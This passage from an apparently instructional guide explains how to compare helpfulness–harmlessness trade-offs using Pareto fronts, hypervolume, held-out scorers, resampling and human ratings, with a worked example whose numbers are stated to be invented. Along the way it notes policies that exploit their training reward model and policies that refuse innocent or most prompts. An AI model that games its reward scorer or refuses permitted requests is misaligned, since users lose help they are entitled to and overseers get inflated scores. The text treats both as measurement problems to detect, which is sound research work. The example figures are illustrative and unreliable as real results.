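After people have rated the responses, a researcher can plot the same policies separately for each scorer and check whether the same method does best in every plot.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Method X trains three policies with reinforcement learning against a reward model and a cost model. X1 is trained with most of the weight on helpfulness, X2 with equal weight on helpfulness and harmlessness, and X3 with most of the weight on harmlessness. Method Y fine-tunes the same reference policy on human-written responses, without a scorer. It produces Y1, which leans towards helpfulness, and Y2, which leans towards harmlessness.

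All five policies and the reference policy answer 500 ordinary requests, which test helpfulness, and 500 risky ones, which test harmlessness. For each prompt, the training scorers, a pair of held-out reward models and human raters choose between each policy's response and the reference policy's, with no ties. The table gives each policy's win rates in percent, with helpfulness first. Bold marks the policies on the front.

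| Policy | Training scorers | Held-out scorers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | **82, 58** | **74, 56** | **70, 54** |
| X2 | **76, 74** | **69, 67** | **64, 60** |
| X3 | **60, 88** | **57, 72** | 52, 66 |
| Y1 | 70, 57 | 68, 58 | **67, 59** |
| Y2 | 58, 72 | **59, 71** | **58, 70** |

Under the training scorers, X2 beats both of method Y's policies on both axes, so the front contains only method X's policies. Under the held-out scorers, Y2 joins the front because it is more helpful than X3 and more harmless than X2. Human raters also judge Y1 more helpful than X2, which puts Y1 on the front. They rate Y2 above X3 on both axes, which removes X3 and leaves two policies from each method on the front.

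The harmlessness win rate of X3, which was trained against the scorers, falls from 88% to 66% between panels, while Method Y's win rates differ by at most 3 percentage points.

### Putting different scorers on a common scale

Ranks are enough to find the front, because whether one policy beats another on both axes depends only on their order. But ranks don't show how far apart the policies are. X2 is more harmless than Y1 by 17 points according to the training scorers and by 1 point according to people, and a plot of ranks would show these leads as the same.

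Subtracting the reference policy's average score removes a reward model's arbitrary zero but not its arbitrary scale. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the scores for the reference policy's responses makes gains on different scorers easier to compare. Suppose X2's harmlessness score is 3.1 above the reference policy's on the training scorer and 0.4 above it on the held-out scorer. If the standard deviations are 2.5 and 0.5, the gains are 1.24 and 0.80 standard deviations.

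Dividing by the reference policy's score doesn't work for reward models, because their zero point is arbitrary. In the GAPO study, Li and colleagues set the starting policy's GPT-4o score to 1 and reported the other policies relative to it. Doing the same with the beaver reward model on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts would have made one version of GAPO look 3.2 times as helpful as the starting policy (7.48 against 2.33). Adding 5 to every reward would reduce that ratio to 1.7.

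Some papers plot fronts with normalized rewards, including *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026). Normalization can hide inflation if it rescales each panel separately to run from 0 to 1. In the example, X3 scores highest on harmlessness under both the training and held-out scorers, so it would be at 1 in both panels even though its win rate falls by 16 points.

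Win rates against the reference policy are usually the best choice, provided that every scorer treats ties the same way. Suppose people label responses safe or harmful, and two responses with the same label count as a tie, worth half a win. If 30% of the reference policy's responses are harmful, a perfectly safe policy has a win rate of only 65%. A reward model that never records a tie could give the same policy 90%. To make the panels comparable, the researcher can convert the model's scores into safe and harmful labels, or ask people to choose the safer response in each pair.

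### Hypervolume

Researchers often summarize a front by its hypervolume, the area between the front and a reference point they choose. If higher scores are better, each policy covers the rectangle between itself and the reference point, and the hypervolume is the area these rectangles cover together.

The reference policy's position, 50% on both axes, is a natural reference point in the example. On the human ratings, X1 is 20 points above it on helpfulness and 4 points above it on harmlessness, so its rectangle has an area of 80. X2 adds a strip 14 points wide and 6 high, with an area of 84. X3 adds a strip 2 points wide and 6 high, with an area of 12. Method X's hypervolume is the sum of these areas, 176.

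| Scorer | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Training scorers | 812 | 260 |
| Held-out scorers | 388 | 261 |
| People | 176 | 241 |

Method X's hypervolume goes from more than three times method Y's to about three quarters of it, even though X has an extra policy to cover more area.

*The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) explains that stretching an axis does not change which front has the larger hypervolume. This requires rescaling the reference point along with the scores. Nonlinear rescaling can change the result. Suppose one policy wins 95% of comparisons on helpfulness and 62% on harmlessness, while another wins 75% on both. Measured from 50% on each axis, their areas are 540 and 625, so the second policy leads. After converting the win rates to Elo differences, which grow faster near 100%, the areas are about 43,500 and 36,400, and the first policy leads.

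Moving the reference point can also reverse a comparison. *Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example in which one set of solutions leads by 44 to 40 with one reference point and trails by 48 to 49 with another. Such a reversal can only happen when neither front is entirely ahead of the other. On the training scores, method X leads with any reference point that is below all the policies on both axes.

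The usual rules for choosing the reference point can make the result depend on which methods a plot includes. Lee and colleagues set each coordinate to the lowest score of any compared method on that axis, minus a tenth of the range. On the example's human ratings, this gives method X an area of 125 and method Y an area of 197. Suppose the plot also includes a third method's policy that complies with every request. This policy wins 65% of comparisons on helpfulness and 10% on harmlessness, so X1 and Y1 beat it on both axes. Including it still lowers the reference point's harmlessness coordinate from 52.4 to 4, and method X then leads by 1,084 to 1,010. Lowering that coordinate adds the most area to the method with the most helpful policy, which is method X because of X1.

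*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) describes a common approach that sets the reference point slightly below the lowest scores on the combined front of all the methods. The third method's policy is behind that front, so it would not affect the reference point. But with the same margin of a tenth of the range, the point's helpfulness coordinate would be 56.8%, so X3, at 52%, would fall outside the measured area.

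A policy that refuses nearly everything can distort hypervolume too. One of Li and colleagues' baselines, trained only to lower the cost, refuses most prompts. It has the best harmlessness score of any policy in their main comparison, so it belongs on the front, although few people would want to use it. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) recommends comparing sets only after removing solutions that no user would want. For a safety plot, that means setting a minimum helpfulness before looking at the results.

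The same paper warns against comparing methods by their average score on each axis. A method can have one policy that beats every one of its rival's policies on both axes and still have worse averages because its other policies are poor.

Hypervolume can also depend almost entirely on one axis. Watanabe (2023), in *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs*, gives an example in which all solutions score nearly the same on one objective. A rare, excellent result on that objective barely changes the hypervolume, while an equally rare result on the other objective multiplies it by 10.9. A harmlessness axis can have this problem if most policies already score near its maximum.

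### What a changed front can mean

If all gains shrink but the order stays the same, the training scores may be inflated, or the held-out scorer may be poor at telling responses apart, which would pull every win rate towards 50%. Policies trained against neither scorer can show which is more likely. In the example, method Y's win rates barely change between the training and held-out panels, so inflation is the better explanation for method X's losses. If every plotted policy was trained against the scorer, the researcher can add a public model that wasn't.

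If the policies are close, their order can change between scorers by chance. A change can also mean that one method exploited the training scorer, or that the scorers define helpfulness or harm differently. After resampling the prompts to rule out chance, the researcher should have people read the responses on which the scorers disagree, without telling them which method produced each one. Harmful responses that the training scorer rated as safe suggest exploitation if most of them came from one method. Disagreements about the same kind of response from every method, such as bare refusals, suggest that the scorers use different definitions.

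One end of a front can also bend back, so that more weight on harmlessness lowers both scores. This happened on Lee and colleagues' held-out plot when policies refused innocent questions. Overoptimization could cause the same bend, as could a harmlessness scorer that partly measures helpfulness. The researcher can first plot risky and innocent prompts separately, because unnecessary refusals should affect only the innocent ones. If the front also bends on risky prompts, the researcher can score earlier checkpoints, some of which would be better than the final policy if overoptimization were the cause. Human harm labels can test whether the scorer partly measures helpfulness. If people consider the refusals safe but the scorer still gives them low harmlessness scores, it is probably measuring something besides harmlessness.

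When one method's policies bunch together or fall far behind, it helps to check the training scores first. If the method looks good on those scores and the problem appears only on the held-out ones, the method has probably learned the training scorer's quirks. The held-out scorer's input may also be formatted incorrectly, which scoring a few obviously good and bad responses should reveal.

When the front collapses on every scorer, the cause is usually the training setup or the objectives. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO, a DPO-based method that also takes its weighting from the prompt, but the policies they trained stayed close together even after several passes through the data. The original team had reported a well-spread front with a larger model and longer training, so Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to their own setup, not the method. Bone Soups also collapsed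 at one setting, the one recommended in its original paper.

When two objectives hardly conflict, there is little trade-off front to plot. On summaries, a general reward model and a faithfulness classifier ordered 44% of response pairs the same way, close to the 50% expected by chance. MAESTRO's policies collapsed to a single point on this task, and even policies trained separately for each weighting spread out only slightly. The conflict was much stronger on BeaverTails, where the helpfulness and harmlessness reward models agreed on only 26% of pairs. Researchers can measure this agreement on the reference policy's responses before training anything.

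### Uncertainty on both axes

Each point on the plot needs an interval for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. With 500 comparisons, X2's human win rate of 64% on helpfulness has a 95% interval of about ±4.2 percentage points. But these intervals can't show how reliably one policy beats another on both axes. The policies answered the same prompts, and a prompt on which the reference policy does badly tends to raise all their win rates. Resampling the prompts takes this into account:

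1. Draw 500 prompts at random from each set, allowing repeats.
2. Recalculate every policy's win rates on the same draw.
3. Record which policies are on the front and which policies beat another on both axes.
4. Repeat several thousand times and report how often each result occurs.

If both axes use the same prompts, each resample should draw one set of prompts and use it for both. Drawing separately for each axis would lose any connection between a response's helpfulness and its harmlessness.

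Suppose any two policies' results in the example have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts. Y2 then beats X3 on both axes in about 97% of resamples of the human ratings, compared with only 89% if the results are treated as unrelated. X2's place on the front is much less certain. X2 leads Y1 by only 1 point on harmlessness and trails it by 3 points on helpfulness, so Y1 beats it on both axes in about 30% of resamples. The plot should therefore show X2 as a doubtful member of the front.

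To see how much the policies would change if they were trained again, the developer has to repeat the training with different random seeds, which control things such as the order of the training data. Resampling prompts doesn't measure this variation. Over five seeds on BeaverTails, the standard deviation of the hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness was 0.22 for MAESTRO and 0.11 for Bone Soups. MAESTRO's lead of 1.12 is about ten standard errors. On summaries, MAESTRO also had the largest hypervolume, at 1.478 against 1.470 for Bone Soups, but that lead is only about a sixth of a standard error. MAESTRO ranked third on summaries when Lee and colleagues averaged the weighted rewards for each stated preference instead of using hypervolume.

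To draw this variation on the plot, Watanabe uses empirical attainment surfaces, which are based on the share of training runs whose front is at least as good as a given position on both axes. With five seeds, the line bounding the positions that at least three runs reached is a typical front, and the lines for at least two and at least four runs form a band around it. The band shows where along the front training is unreliable, which a single hypervolume can't show. Watanabe also warns that the standard error of a hypervolume can be extremely small when nearly all its variation comes from one axis.

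Papers should also report how they chose their runs. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), training with one algorithm varied so much that the team ran every method three times and reported only the fastest run to converge, so the results reflect good runs rather than typical ones. If the fastest run were also the highest-scoring, its score would be about 0.85 standard deviations above the method's average. Even with equal attempts, a method with less reliable training would gain more from this rule.

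### When human ratings are unaffordable

Before giving up on human ratings, a researcher should work out which comparisons the main claim depends on. In the example, to test whether X3 is better than Y2, people would need to rate responses from only those two policies and the reference policy, instead of all five. A direct comparison between X3 and Y2 would need only the responses from those two.

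If even that costs too much, researchers can re-score the responses with several held-out scorers that differ in data, base model and rubric. They can also read 50 random responses from each policy without knowing which policy wrote them. For five policies, this takes 12.5 hours at three minutes per response. Reading the responses can expose gibberish, unnecessary refusals and obvious manipulation of a judge, but not rare harm. If none of a policy's 50 responses is harmful, its true harm rate could still be about 6%.

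Without human ratings, the researcher can't claim that people would find a policy safer or more helpful, or that one method gives people a better trade-off. The researcher also can't give a true harm rate, say how much of a gain is real, or rule out overoptimization. In the example, method X still has a larger hypervolume than method Y on the held-out scores, so those scores alone would have supported the wrong conclusion about people's preferences.

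The researcher can still make a narrower claim: method X raises the two training scores more than method Y does, and it keeps a smaller lead on the named held-out scorers. The title, abstract and figure caption should make the same claim.

### What to report

Each axis label should name the scorer as well as the quality it is meant to measure. *UniARM* (2026) calls the reward models on its helpfulness and harmlessness axes "oracles", which makes their scores sound more authoritative than they may be.

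Axis names can also hide what a scorer measures. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) scores harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF with a toxicity classifier and helpfulness with a word count capped at 120. The classifier detects toxic language, not polite help with a dangerous request, so the harmlessness score was already 0.999 before training. The paper explains both measures, but a reader who saw only the labels "helpful" and "harmless" could easily misread the plot.

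KL divergence belongs in the report because one method may have had more freedom than another to move away from the reference policy. Lee and colleagues found that weakening the KL penalty improved MAESTRO's fronts, but they caution that part of the gain may come from the higher KL target in those runs.

| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Scorer lineage | Each scorer's exact version, training data, base model and annotators, and any role in training each policy |
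| Selection procedure | How many settings, checkpoints and seeds each method had, which scorer chose among them, and any runs left out |
| KL divergence | The measured divergence of each policy from the reference policy, with the penalty and target used in training |
| Held-out results | The full front under every held-out scorer, including unfavourable ones, with intervals and the reference point for any hypervolume |
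| Human audit | For each policy, the number of responses rated, how the researcher chose them, and the judge's rates of missed harm and false alarms |
| Rubrics | The exact instructions for judges and people, including the rules for refusals and ties |
| Responses | The prompts, every policy's responses and all the individual scores, with controlled access for dangerous material |

The responses are the most useful item to release, because other researchers can then redraw the front with new scorers or pay for the human ratings that the original team couldn't afford.
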